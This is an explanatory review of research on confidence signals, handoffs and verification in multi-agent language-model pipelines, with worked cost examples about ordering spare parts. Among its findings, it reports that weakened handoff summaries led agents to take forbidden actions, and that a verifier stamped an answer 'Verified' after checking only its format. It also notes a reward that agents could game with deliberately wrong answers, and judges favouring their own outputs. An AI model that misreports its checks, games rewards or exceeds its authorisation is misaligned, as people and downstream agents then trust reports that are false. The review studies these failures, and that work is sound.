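| Summarised the work over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted the requirement into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case or an earlier exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
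| Summarised the work in a format that preserved its structure | 27.8% | 0% |

The researchers designed most of these conditions to put pressure on the requirement, so the rates don't show how often ordinary handoffs weaken a requirement. A smaller comparison, with 48 runs per version, comes closer to measuring this. A light summary weakened the requirement in 25% of runs and never led to a forbidden action. What the paper calls a normal handoff weakened it in every run and led to a forbidden action in 54.2% of them.

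The last agent also had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it from acting, which contributed to the forbidden actions. An agent was therefore following its instructions when it read that approval was a formality and sent the summary. The forbidden actions are better evidence about the wording of the handoffs than about the agent's judgement.

Sun and colleagues tested remedies on 64 handoffs, most of which no longer preserved the requirement, and ran each one in two set-ups. Without repair, the last agent chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. They then added four facts to each handoff: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what the agent could do in the meantime. With these additions, the agent never chose the forbidden action, and it recognised the requirement in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%.

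The instruction to stop mattered most. When the repair left it out, recognition fell to 40.6% and the agent still chose the forbidden action 7% of the time. In a separate test, adding only the instruction to stop cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition cut them to 73.4%. A receiving agent apparently needs to be told which actions to avoid as well as what is uncertain. However, the repairs could also update the handoff's recommended action, so some of the improvement may have come from the new recommendation.

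Another remedy was to leave the handoff unchanged and tell the last agent to check for visible authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, almost as low as with the full repair. But the record was still wrong, so a later agent that received it without the same instruction could still make the mistake. Every task in the study had a real obstacle, so the results can't show how often either remedy would stop an agent that was free to act.

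### Training agents to send a score and use it

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents MASCAL, a method in which the answering agent and the receiving agent both learn to work with a confidence score. In the main set-up, a planner extracts a first sub-question from a larger question. The answering agent runs one search and answers the sub-question. The receiving agent gets this answer with its evidence and score, and can search twice more before it answers the whole question. All the agents start from the same model, Qwen3-8B.

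After giving its answer, the answering agent writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it and then outputs one of two markers, for high or low confidence. The score comes from the values the model calculates for the two markers before it picks one:

c = σ(z_high − z_low).

The function σ converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a difference of 1.39 gives 0.8.

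Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model with three separate signals:

1. A right answer in the required format earns a reward, which changes only how the agent searches, reasons and answers.
2. A second reward uses Hathidara's squared formula, so it is higher the closer the score is to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Here it changes only the written analysis.
3. A direct correction raises the score after right answers and lowers it after wrong ones.

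The separation matters because the second reward is just as high for a wrong answer with a score of 0 as for a right answer with a score of 1. If that reward also shaped the answers, an agent could earn it by consistently giving wrong answers and scoring them 0.

The researchers next freeze the answering agent and train the receiving agent on the answering agent's actual reports, including the wrong ones. The receiving agent gets the same three signals for its own answer and score. The training puts extra weight on choices that the incoming score influenced, but the receiving agent is given no formula for how much to rely on a report at 0.8 compared with one at 0.4.

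To find those choices, the software hides the incoming score and recalculates the probability of each token the receiving agent wrote. Suppose the token that starts a new search had a probability of 0.6 with the score visible and 0.2 with it hidden. Then

influence = tanh(|log 0.6 − log 0.2|) = 0.8, and

learning weight = 1 + 0.5 × (influence − average influence).

If the average influence over the output is 0.1, this token gets a weight of 1.35. A token that the score didn't affect gets 0.95. Training therefore reinforces a search prompted by a low score more strongly if the final answer is right, and discourages it more strongly if the answer is wrong.

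Fan and colleagues tested the method on questions that require several searches, and on logic and maths problems where the receiving agent reviewed a complete answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

| Task | One trained agent | Same system, trained without confidence | MASCAL | MASCAL, score hidden | MASCAL, random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, one report | 50.5 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
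| Search, two reports | 50.5 | 54.8 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Logic review | 71.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 |
| Maths review | 72.8 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

With one report and no confidence score, two trained agents did worse than one agent working alone. With a score, they did 8.5 points better than the single agent and 11.5 points better than they had without one.

Much of that last figure comes from 2Wiki, one of the three search data sets, where accuracy rose 19.8 points, from 47.3% to 67.1%. The gains on the other two were 6.0 and 8.7 points. The 2Wiki baseline, the trained system without confidence, was unusually weak, since even the untrained multi-agent system scored 50.3%.

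### How much the number itself contributes

MASCAL's training and messages both differ from those of the system that doesn't pass confidence, so the gain could come from either. Hiding the confidence score from a trained receiving agent helps to separate the two effects. In searches with one report, hiding it removed 9.0 points of the 11.5-point gain. It removed 1.3 of the 5.8 points in the maths reviews and 0.3 of the 2.7 points in the logic reviews.

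The receiving agent therefore relied heavily on the confidence score when it had only a short report on part of a question. When it could read a full solution and work through the problem itself, most of the benefit came from the training. The loss in the search tasks may be somewhat exaggerated, because the agent had trained only on reports with a score and was unfamiliar with reports that lacked one.

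In the reviews, random scores reduced accuracy more than missing ones did. On maths, accuracy was 77.4% with the score hidden and 73.1% with a random one. An agent that has learned to trust a score can be misled by it even when it can read the whole solution.

The scores also changed what the receiving agent did. It searched more when incoming confidence was low, and it revised more answers in the reviews. That is the right direction, but the agent could search up to twice without penalty, so the results don't show whether it searched the right amount.

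Fan and colleagues also removed the direct correction from the receiving agent's training. In the set-up with two reports, accuracy fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of the system without confidence. This test doesn't show that an uncalibrated signal can be worse than none, as they conclude, because it changed only the receiving agent's training and not the answering agents' scores. The random scores are better evidence for that conclusion.

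MASCAL has practical limits too. When the agents wrote their confidence as ordinary text instead of using the two markers, accuracy in searches with one report dropped to 50.0%, so the method seems to need access to the model's token values. Training also needs questions whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. Gains were smaller in longer chains, with accuracy on four-step questions rising from 17.2% to 20.2%.

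### Confidence in a debate

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a mathematical model of why debates between agents often work no better than a simple vote. In the model, each agent counts the answers it sees and moves towards the more common ones. If the agents are identical and every answer counts equally, an agent's expected chance of being right stays the same from round to round.

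Weighting answers by confidence can improve on a plain count if confident answers are right more often. Suppose two agents each give the right answer with a confidence of 9 out of 10, and three each give the same wrong answer with a confidence of 4. The wrong answer wins a plain count by 3 to 2, but the right answer wins the weighted count by 18 to 12. If the wrong agents were the confident ones, weighting would make the debate worse.

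Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state a confidence from 0 to 10 and to revise their answers based on other agents' scores. The reward combined the correctness of the answer with a logarithmic score for the stated confidence. Before scaling, the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. The squared formula in MASCAL gives penalties of 0.81 and 0.98, so the logarithmic score penalizes near-certainty in a wrong answer much more.

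For comparison, the same models were also trained without a confidence reward to pick the best answer in a debate. Both versions started from a deliberately varied set of first answers. Averaged over six data sets, the version trained with the reward scored 2.0 points higher for Qwen and 0.9 points higher for Llama. The largest gain on a single data set was 5.2 points, for Qwen on common-sense questions. Llama scored very slightly lower with the reward on school maths.

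These gains are much closer to MASCAL's gains in the reviews than to its gains in the search tasks. This is plausibly because debaters, like reviewers, can work on the full question themselves, so another agent's score adds less to what they already know. The study trains agents to state confidence and to use it at the same time, so it can't show which helped more.

Fan and colleagues tested the debate method as a rival to MASCAL, on tasks it was not designed for. It scored 2.3 points higher than the system trained without confidence in searches with one report, but 4.4 points lower in the logic reviews and 7.6 points lower in the maths reviews.

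### Doubt inherited along a chain

In a longer chain, the last agent may be very sure of its own step and still pass on an early mistake. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculate the combined risk with a formula that needs no training. For an agent with one input, it is

r = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − a × r_prev).

Here u is the chance that the agent makes an error of its own, r_prev is the chance that its input is wrong, and a is the chance that it accepts a wrong input. The result r is the chance that its output is wrong.

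Suppose one agent finds a part number, a second checks that the part fits the pump, and a third writes the order:

| Agent | Own chance of error (u) | Chance of accepting a wrong input (a) | Chance that its output is wrong (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the number | 20% | no input | 20% |
| Checks the fit | 10% | 90% | 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 26.2% |
| Writes the order | 5% | 80% | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.262) = 24.9% |

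The third agent could honestly report 95% confidence in its own work, although the order has only about a 75% chance of being right. If the agent accepted only 30% of wrong inputs, the risk of a wrong order would fall to 12.5%.

Wrong inputs aren't labeled in a running system, so PropUQ-MAS has each agent report how much it accepted each input. The reports helped predict whether an error would spread. When an input was wrong, the receiving agent repeated the error 5% of the time in the group with the lowest reported acceptance and 97% of the time in the group with the highest. But the reports added little to the final scores. In tests with Qwen3-8B, assuming full acceptance everywhere lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01 on average, so most of the improvement came from including the earlier agents' uncertainty at all.

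Liu and colleagues tested systems of four agents on school maths, medical questions and programming. The formula raised the AUROC for final answers by a median of 7.3% relative to that of the last agent's own score. In one chain running Qwen3-8B on medical questions, it rose from 0.600 to 0.791. But combining poor scores doesn't reliably produce a good one. With Qwen3-4B on school maths, the AUROC rose only from 0.466 to 0.501, which is no better than chance.

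The formula also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, and it counts every additional input as added risk. If a receiving agent fully accepts one part number with a 20% chance of being wrong, it inherits a 20% risk. If a second agent independently reports the same number with the same chance of error, the inherited risk rises to 36%, although agreement would normally make the number more credible.

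In one of the paper's cases, a summarising agent received three answers to a maths question, accepted two wrong ones and mostly rejected the right one. Its own uncertainty was 10%, and the formula raised this to 46.9%, which was a useful warning. But the formula uses only the scores, so it would have given the same 46.9% if the two accepted answers had been right.

The formula could also count the same doubt twice, because it requires the chance that an agent makes an error of its own, and an agent's stated confidence may already reflect doubt about its input. Liu and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked right outputs above wrong ones. No agent in these tests used the scores to decide whether to check.

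### Passing on an agent's internal state

Even if the 25% risk in the order is accurate, it doesn't show what kind of uncertainty it reflects. Shi and colleagues argue that a written explanation is also incomplete, because it leaves out whatever the agent doesn't put into words. They propose passing on part of the answering agent's internal state (the same numbers that probes read), which may still reflect the competing options.

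A system could pass on information from the answering model's internal state in several ways. It could convert the state into a risk score, which is simple but again produces a single number. It could turn the state into a few vectors and add them to the next model's input. Or it could give the next model some of the answering model's intermediate computations directly.

Shi and colleagues tested how much information about an agent's uncertainty different signals preserve. An agent running Qwen-1.5B used web search to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. It answered each question 20 times. Software grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question as uncertain if its answers varied widely. A separate predictor then tried to guess the label from the agent's answer and one additional signal.

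| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The internal state worked best, but this doesn't prove that a single number carries too little information. The label came from a single number, the spread of the 20 answers, so a score that included this number would have predicted the label perfectly. The score in the test was evidently a poor estimate of the spread, while the internal state allowed a better estimate without 20 runs at the handoff.

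The accuracy figures also need a baseline. In a related breakdown, 77% to 82% of the questions counted as highly uncertain. If the comparison used the same cut-off, always guessing "uncertain" would have been right about 79% of the time, as often as the predictor with the written description. The predictor only guessed a label, so the test doesn't show whether a receiving agent would make better decisions if it received an internal state.

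Passing internal states is also difficult in practice. As with probing, the operator needs access to the answering model's internals. The two models must also be compatible, because one model generally can't use another's internal numbers. People can't read these numbers either, so an engineer investigating a wrong order would find no stated reason for doubt in the log. Shi and colleagues recommend sending a readable summary as well.

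### Keeping the alternatives

A receiving agent that has only an answer and a score can reject the answer but has no information about what should replace it. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, addresses this by passing on a list of possible answers, each with a probability and some of the internal state behind it. A trained component updates the probabilities when new evidence arrives.

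In one version, the update starts with a weighted average of the inherited probabilities and those that the new evidence suggests. Suppose a supplier's agent is choosing between three bearings, and a maintenance record then turns up that favours bearing B. With equal weights, the result is:

| Bearing | Inherited | From the new record | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 20% | 32.5% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 55% |
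| C | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |

LProp then adjusts each probability using the internal state and the evidence. An agent that had received only "bearing A, 45%" could have inferred that A was doubtful, but not that B had been almost as likely from the start.

In the experiments, one agent formed its list from private evidence, and a receiving agent got the list and then further public evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.831 with LProp and 0.787 with the best of four other methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, it scored 0.725 with LProp and 0.675 with the best other method. Shi and colleagues report that LProp had the highest scores and used the fewest tokens in all eight combinations of model and data set.

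The yes-or-no results provide little evidence about whether listing alternatives helps. If an agent gives "yes" a probability of 60%, the receiving agent already knows that "no" has 40%. The gain on these questions must come from something else, such as the internal state or the trained update. Shi and colleagues report that the internal state improved error correction beyond what answer probabilities alone achieved.

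The list also stays fixed after the first agent writes it. LProp can reserve some probability for an unlisted answer, but it can't identify that answer. If the right bearing isn't on the list, new evidence can only make the receiving agent doubt all the listed options, and the agent then needs another source.

### What the receiving agent can do with each signal

Each kind of signal gives the receiving agent different options:

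| Signal | What it lets the receiving agent do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Compare the answer with its acceptance threshold and decide whether a check is worth the price | Doesn't indicate what to check |
| A verbal caveat | Choose a suitable question or check | A later agent can soften it or drop it |
| Alternatives with evidence | Look for the fact that would decide between them, and switch to another answer | The right answer may not be on the list |
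| Internal states | Let a trained component estimate the risk or update the probabilities | Needs access to compatible models, and people can't read it |

The first three fit in an ordinary text message, so a system can send all three together. The ordering agent from the earlier example loses 100 dollars on a wrong part and can buy a universal part for an extra 30. Suppose it receives this message: "The part is number 4471 (60%) or 4478 (35%), depending on the pump version. The serial number shows which version it is. Do not order before reading it."

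If the agent receives only "4471, 60%", ordering that part would cost 40 dollars on average, so it should buy the universal part for 30 dollars. With the full message, it can read the serial number and order the matching part. The only remaining risk is the 5% chance that neither part number is right, which costs 5 dollars on average, so reading the serial number is worth up to 25 dollars. The instruction not to order also makes it harder for another agent to pass on the missing serial number as a detail to settle later.

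## Experiments on asking again and on independent checks

Most answers arrive without a message like that, so the receiving agent has to get any further information itself. It can repeat the question, reword it, ask what the answer is based on, ask a different model, or check the answer with a tool, a source or a checking agent.

### Repeating the question

Asking a question again exposes a mistake only if the answering agent doesn't repeat it. In the spare-part example, asking again had no value once the agent repeated wrong answers more than about 83% of the time.

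*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often wrong answers to the same question match. Two Qwen3 models answered each question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random were the same. If three of five wrong answers are B, one is C and one is D, the chance is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 30%.

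| Benchmark | 8B model, no reasoning | 8B model, reasoning | 32B model, no reasoning | 32B model, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA (science, four options) | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge, ten options) | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

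If the models had picked wrong options at random, two wrong answers would coincide a third of the time on GPQA and 11% of the time on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that were answered wrongly at least twice both with and without reasoning. This check matters because a reasoning model gets fewer questions wrong, and those may be of a different kind.

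The repeat rate w in the earlier calculation is lower than these percentages because the second answer is sometimes right, so asking again still has some value. On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors found with a single answer, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, but used roughly eight times the compute.

Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the eight votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues did find gains from using confidence in debates, but their models had been trained to state and use it.

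Agreement between repeated answers can also be a poor guide to whether they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected for a course assignment, with 50 answers to each question in each run. In 77% of GPT-4.1's runs on GPQA, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was right in only 52% of those runs, compared with 48% of all runs. Agreement was a better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. Its majority answer was right in 58% of all runs and 72% of those with high agreement.

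These results come from 2025 models on a very hard test, and the answer key may be wrong for some questions. The students' runs also didn't record the exact model version, but a smaller repeat with a recorded version showed the same pattern.

### Rewording the question

A model may repeat an answer because of an irrelevant detail in the question, such as the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content across all orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. A receiving agent can shuffle the options to check whether an apparently firm answer depends on their order, and doing so takes little compute.

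*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that models gave more distinct answers as they answered more paraphrases of a question. Rewording therefore reveals instability that exact repetition can hide, but a receiving agent with three different answers still has to find out which, if any, is right.

Other errors persist when the prompt is reworded. In Ding's study, students wrote their own prompts, yet for 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave every student who tested the question a wrong answer with high agreement. The "every student" requirement is weaker than it sounds, because on average only two or three students tested each question under the same conditions.

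*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a related problem in tests on clinical cases that present a known error in different forms. Models that were more consistent in general reproduced the known errors more often. This held only between models, and a given model's consistency on a topic did not predict its errors on that topic. An operator could use the result when choosing a model, but a receiving agent couldn't use it to judge a single answer.

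Automatic rewording may not produce a new question. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit in which a model asked for two rewordings of each question returned the same rewording twice for 138 of 200 questions. A program should compare the new wording with the old before the agent asks again.

Varying the instructions instead of the question had mixed results in *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared a single agent with six multi-agent designs on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks. All of them used GPT-4.1, and each design was run three times. One design, EvoAgent, answers each task under a range of generated prompts, ranks the answers by how well they agree and combines the top five. It got 79.7% of the tasks right, compared with 76.7% for the single agent, but used 27% more tokens.

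About two-thirds of that net gain came from one benchmark, a set of varied reasoning puzzles where accuracy rose from 78.3% to 94.6%. On competition maths, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 36.7%. On GAIA, which requires web searches and file inspection, EvoAgent did slightly worse than the single agent in one run and used more than three times as many tokens.

### Asking for clarification or evidence

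Asking for clarification can help where repeating the question can't, because it adds information. If the supplier's agent always assumes the common version of the pump, it will give the same part number every time. If the ordering agent asks which version the answer assumes, it learns that it needs to read the serial number. If it has no way to find that number, it will know why the answer is uncertain but still won't be able to resolve the uncertainty.

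A request for evidence works in a similar way. If the ordering agent asks "Which catalogue page is this from?", it can look up the page, whereas asking "Are you sure?" only gets the supplier's agent to judge its own answer again.

The designs that Fu and colleagues tested have no step for asking what a task means, so their results don't measure how much asking would help. In a separate case study, they used Claude Code, a coding agent that can also manage a team of agents, and its verifier could return an answer to the agent that produced it. In the four logs that recorded messages between agents, verifiers judged an answer in five messages but never sent one back or asked for a correction. Four logs are far too few to estimate a rate, and the answers may not have needed correcting, but they do show that an agent allowed to ask won't necessarily do so.

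### Asking a different model

A second answer is usually more useful if it comes from a different model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. On one set of problems, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that knowing one error doesn't help predict the other.

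Larger commercial models also share many errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A receiving agent needs a record to identify the best model, but if it has one, asking that model once would be cheaper and more accurate than polling all 15.

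Stronger models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this across large collections of test results, including for models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same among models that judge which of two responses is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Leading models shared fewer errors with open-weight models than with one another.

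Strong models may share errors partly because they answer most ordinary questions correctly, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from trick questions and faulty answer keys, which affect other strong models too. Whatever the cause, the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. A weaker model from outside the leading group may make errors that are more independent, but it also makes more errors.

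Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 such questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. The general popularity of each option alone would have produced matches on 27% to 38% of these questions. The match rate was statistically significantly higher than this baseline for Haiku and Sonnet, but not for Opus.

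Sending doubtful questions to a larger model can also fail if the larger model isn't more accurate. In a simulation, Ding sent questions to more expensive models when a cheap model's answers disagreed with each other. The best version of this policy was right 36% of the time, compared with 40% for always using GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1, at the top of the chain, was right only 33% of the time on these questions.

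### When the agents talk before they vote

These measurements all come from models that answered separately. If agents read one another's answers first, their agreement also reflects how readily they copy. Suppose 15 agents answer separately. Nine of them (60%) say A, and the other six each say something different. The six then read the others' answers, and four of them switch to A because it is the most common. A now has 87% of the votes, although nobody has found new evidence for it, and its share would have risen just as much if A were wrong.

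In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared letting agents communicate with having the same agents vote separately. They built the agents by combining four small open-weight models with five ways of prompting, and tested them on five benchmarks. In a debate, every agent saw all the others' first answers and could revise its own. In a chain, each agent saw all the earlier answers. In a tree, answers passed upwards from pairs of agents. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, only one central agent saw the others' answers.

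For each arrangement, the table shows how often agents got a question wrong that they got right when voting separately, and how often the reverse happened. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| Arrangement | Right to wrong, TruthfulQA | Wrong to right, TruthfulQA | Right to wrong, GSM8K | Wrong to right, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
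| Hub and spoke | 23.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 24.9% |
| Debate | 25.6% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 54.7% |
| Chain | 31.7% | 9.5% | 6.1% | 54.5% |
| Tree | 30.5% | 7.5% | 6.6% | 43.7% |

Communication probably didn't cause most of the right-to-wrong changes that Huang and colleagues attribute to it. In the hub-and-spoke arrangement, all agents but one answer without seeing any other agent's answer, so nearly all the changes there must be random variation between runs. On TruthfulQA, the chain changed about 9 more right answers in 100 to wrong ones than hub-and-spoke did, and debate only 2 or 3 more. On GSM8K, communication corrected many mistakes without measurably increasing right-to-wrong changes.

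The effect on calibration was also mixed. When an answer's share of the votes served as its confidence score, the average calibration error was 18.0% for separate votes, 14.6% after a debate and 19.5% in a chain. On GSM8K, the shares from separate votes were often lower than the actual accuracy, because wrong agents gave many different answers and the right answer won with a modest share. Discussion can raise that share and bring it closer to the actual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, vote shares were often too high, especially in a chain. Agreement after discussion is therefore most misleading where many agents start with the same misconception.

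Huang and colleagues propose CAGE-CAL, which estimates the chance that the winning answer is right. It builds a network linking agents that communicated or that tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. It builds a second network from the same agents' separate answers, and a trained model compares the two.

CAGE-CAL had an average calibration error of 5.6% and an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 18.0% and 0.728 for the raw vote share. A simple rescaling reduced the vote share's calibration error to 7.0% but barely changed its AUROC, so CAGE-CAL's main advantage is in separating right answers from wrong ones. CAGE-CAL performed nearly as well on an arrangement left out of its training, with an AUROC of 0.822.

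The comparison with separate votes contributed little to this result. A version that used only the network of agents that had talked to each other reached 0.813. Adding the second network raised this to 0.819, an increase smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit came from information about which agents tend to fail together. Building the second network also requires every agent to answer again on its own, so an operator might reasonably leave it out.

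Huang and colleagues also estimated what makes two agents right or wrong together. Compared with separate voting, a chain raised the correlation between agents by 18 percentage points and a debate by 12. Sharing a model raised it by 10 points, and sharing a style of prompt by only 1. The model figure is uncertain, because sharing a model explained almost none of the variation between pairs in the same analysis. Still, giving one model several job titles seems a weak way to get independent opinions.

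### Agents that check other agents

Fu and colleagues tested several designs in which agents discuss or review an answer. All of them ran on the same model as the single agent:

| Design | How it reaches an answer | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | Combines answers to varied prompts | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| Single agent | Works alone with tools | 76.7% | 1 |
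| ChatEval | Three experts discuss, and a fourth agent extracts the result | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | Two agents debate, and a third combines their answers | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | A controller divides the task among other agents | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | One agent gives another feedback | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | A critic reviews the answer | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. ChatEval followed detailed formatting instructions 85.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the single agent, but solved only 4.4% of the competition maths problems, compared with 48.9%. AutoGen also beat the single agent on the formatting instructions, where a critic can compare the text with the request, but scored 41.1% on a set of hard maths problems, compared with the single agent's 67.7%. AutoGen's critic had no tools and didn't see the full record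 of the other agent's tool use. These comparisons are of whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the critic.

Some reviews lost answers that were already right. In one ChatEval run on school maths, Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the final output for 371 problems. The group corrected 6 wrong answers and lost 36 right ones. In one problem, a basket holds 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges, and someone eats 2 pieces. The first expert and the last agent in the discussion both said 12, but the system's final output was 10 because the error was introduced after the discussion, when no agent was checking.

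A check can also miss the content by testing only an answer's format and consistency, as happened in the Claude Code workflow. One agent was asked how many nonindigenous crocodiles were recorded in Florida from 2000 to 2020, using a US Geological Survey database. It answered 11 and named the database, but the trace shows no lookup. The verifier was told to check the answer's format and then "assess answer validity as best as possible". According to the trace, it confirmed that 11 was a valid whole number and that the reasoning was consistent, then forwarded the answer under the heading "Verified: answer and format".

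The answer was right, but if the first agent had made up the number 14, it would also have been a whole number with a consistent explanation. A writing agent that receives the word "verified" can't tell whether the verifier opened the database or only read the sentence.

The same verifier confirmed an answer of 23 to a question that, according to the log, was about the sum of the years of two paintings in an American museum. That sum would normally be several thousand. Fu and colleagues shortened the task texts in these logs and don't report whether 23 was correct, so the original question may have been different. If the logged wording is accurate, checking whether 23 was a plausible size would have exposed the error.

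The Claude Code workflow was right on 110 of the 165 GAIA tasks, compared with 62 for the single agent, and used far fewer tokens. It ran on different software with different limits, and Fu and colleagues didn't test it without the verifier, so the result doesn't show whether the verifier helped.

Models still miss many errors when clearly instructed to find them. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the verifier given the strictest prompt found the correct error in 108 of 140 faulty proofs. In the other 32 (23%), it missed the error or objected to something else. Another model had marked the errors, so the count depends on that model's accuracy. Small models missed errors more often than leading ones, by 13 percentage points on average, but raised about as many false alarms.

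A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested rewordings that human reviewers had rated as largely equivalent and found low agreement between the resulting verdicts. An operator should therefore measure a judge's error rates with the exact prompt it will use. Choosing a judge from the answering agent's own family adds another risk. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites research in which judges approved too many answers from models whose behaviour was closely related to their own. Judges also showed a related bias towards their own answers, which using several judges reduced but did not remove.

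### Checks that a program can run

A test, a calculation or a database query avoids some of these problems, because its result doesn't depend on how politely the answer is phrased or how confidently it is explained. In the fruit problem, one line of code comparing the discussion's last answer with the final output would have caught the change from 12 to 10. For a spare part, a program could confirm that the part number is in the current catalogue and that the part's dimensions match the pump's.

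The program checks only what it was written to check. The catalogue query can confirm that part 4471 exists, but the part may still belong to the other version of the pump. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the code and the test, the code can pass the test and still be wrong. A test that comes from the person who made the request, or from a separate specification, is better evidence.

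An executable check can also use little enough compute to run at every handoff, like the one in Singh and Pawar's financial chain, but that check had reference values to compare with. No such program exists for a question such as which of two suppliers is more reliable, so a model or a person has to judge the evidence.

### When to stop

Each of these remedies can go on indefinitely, so an agent needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest is a limit on rounds. In the designs Fu and colleagues tested, AutoGen's answering agent and critic took turns for up to five rounds, while CAMEL allowed up to three and could stop earlier if the reviewing agent was satisfied. A limit would have stopped the endless requests that Shekkizhar and colleagues saw, but it applies whether or not another round would help. In a comparison of older GAIA runs, ChatEval used 5.7 times as many tokens as Jarvis but got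 fewer of the 163 tasks right (62, compared with 77).

Another rule is to stop once the answers agree. If a receiving agent plans to ask five times and take the majority answer, it can stop after three identical answers, because the other two can't change the result. Ding simulated a rule that stopped at consensus and found that it needed an average of 19.8 answers per question instead of 50. The error rate was 60.3% either way, so the rule reduced repetition without making the answers reliable.

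The agent should therefore treat agreement as a reason to stop repeating the question, and decide separately whether to accept the answer. If a mistake would do serious harm, it can use a check that would catch a repeated error, such as looking the answer up. If the answers disagree, it can ask a few more times when the variation looks random, or ask for clarification when they seem to reflect different readings of the question. In either case, it should stop when no remaining check could change what it does or be worth the resources it uses.

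Stopping is harder when the agent has no fallback. Fu and colleagues' shared instructions told agents that a failure or a reply of "None found" was not acceptable. This makes sense in a benchmark where a wrong answer and no answer both score zero. But an agent that orders parts under the same instruction would buy a part it had good reason to think was wrong.

The agent can usually still do nothing, and the cost of doing nothing can replace F in the acceptance threshold. Suppose there is no universal part, a wrong part costs $100, and leaving the machine idle until a person can look at it costs $60. The threshold is then 1 − 60/100, so the agent should order the suggested part if it is more than 40% likely to be right. If leaving the machine idle costs $150, the agent should order the most likely part however doubtful it is, because waiting costs more than a wrong order. It should also mark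 the order as unverified, so that a later agent or a person knows what to check if the part doesn't fit.

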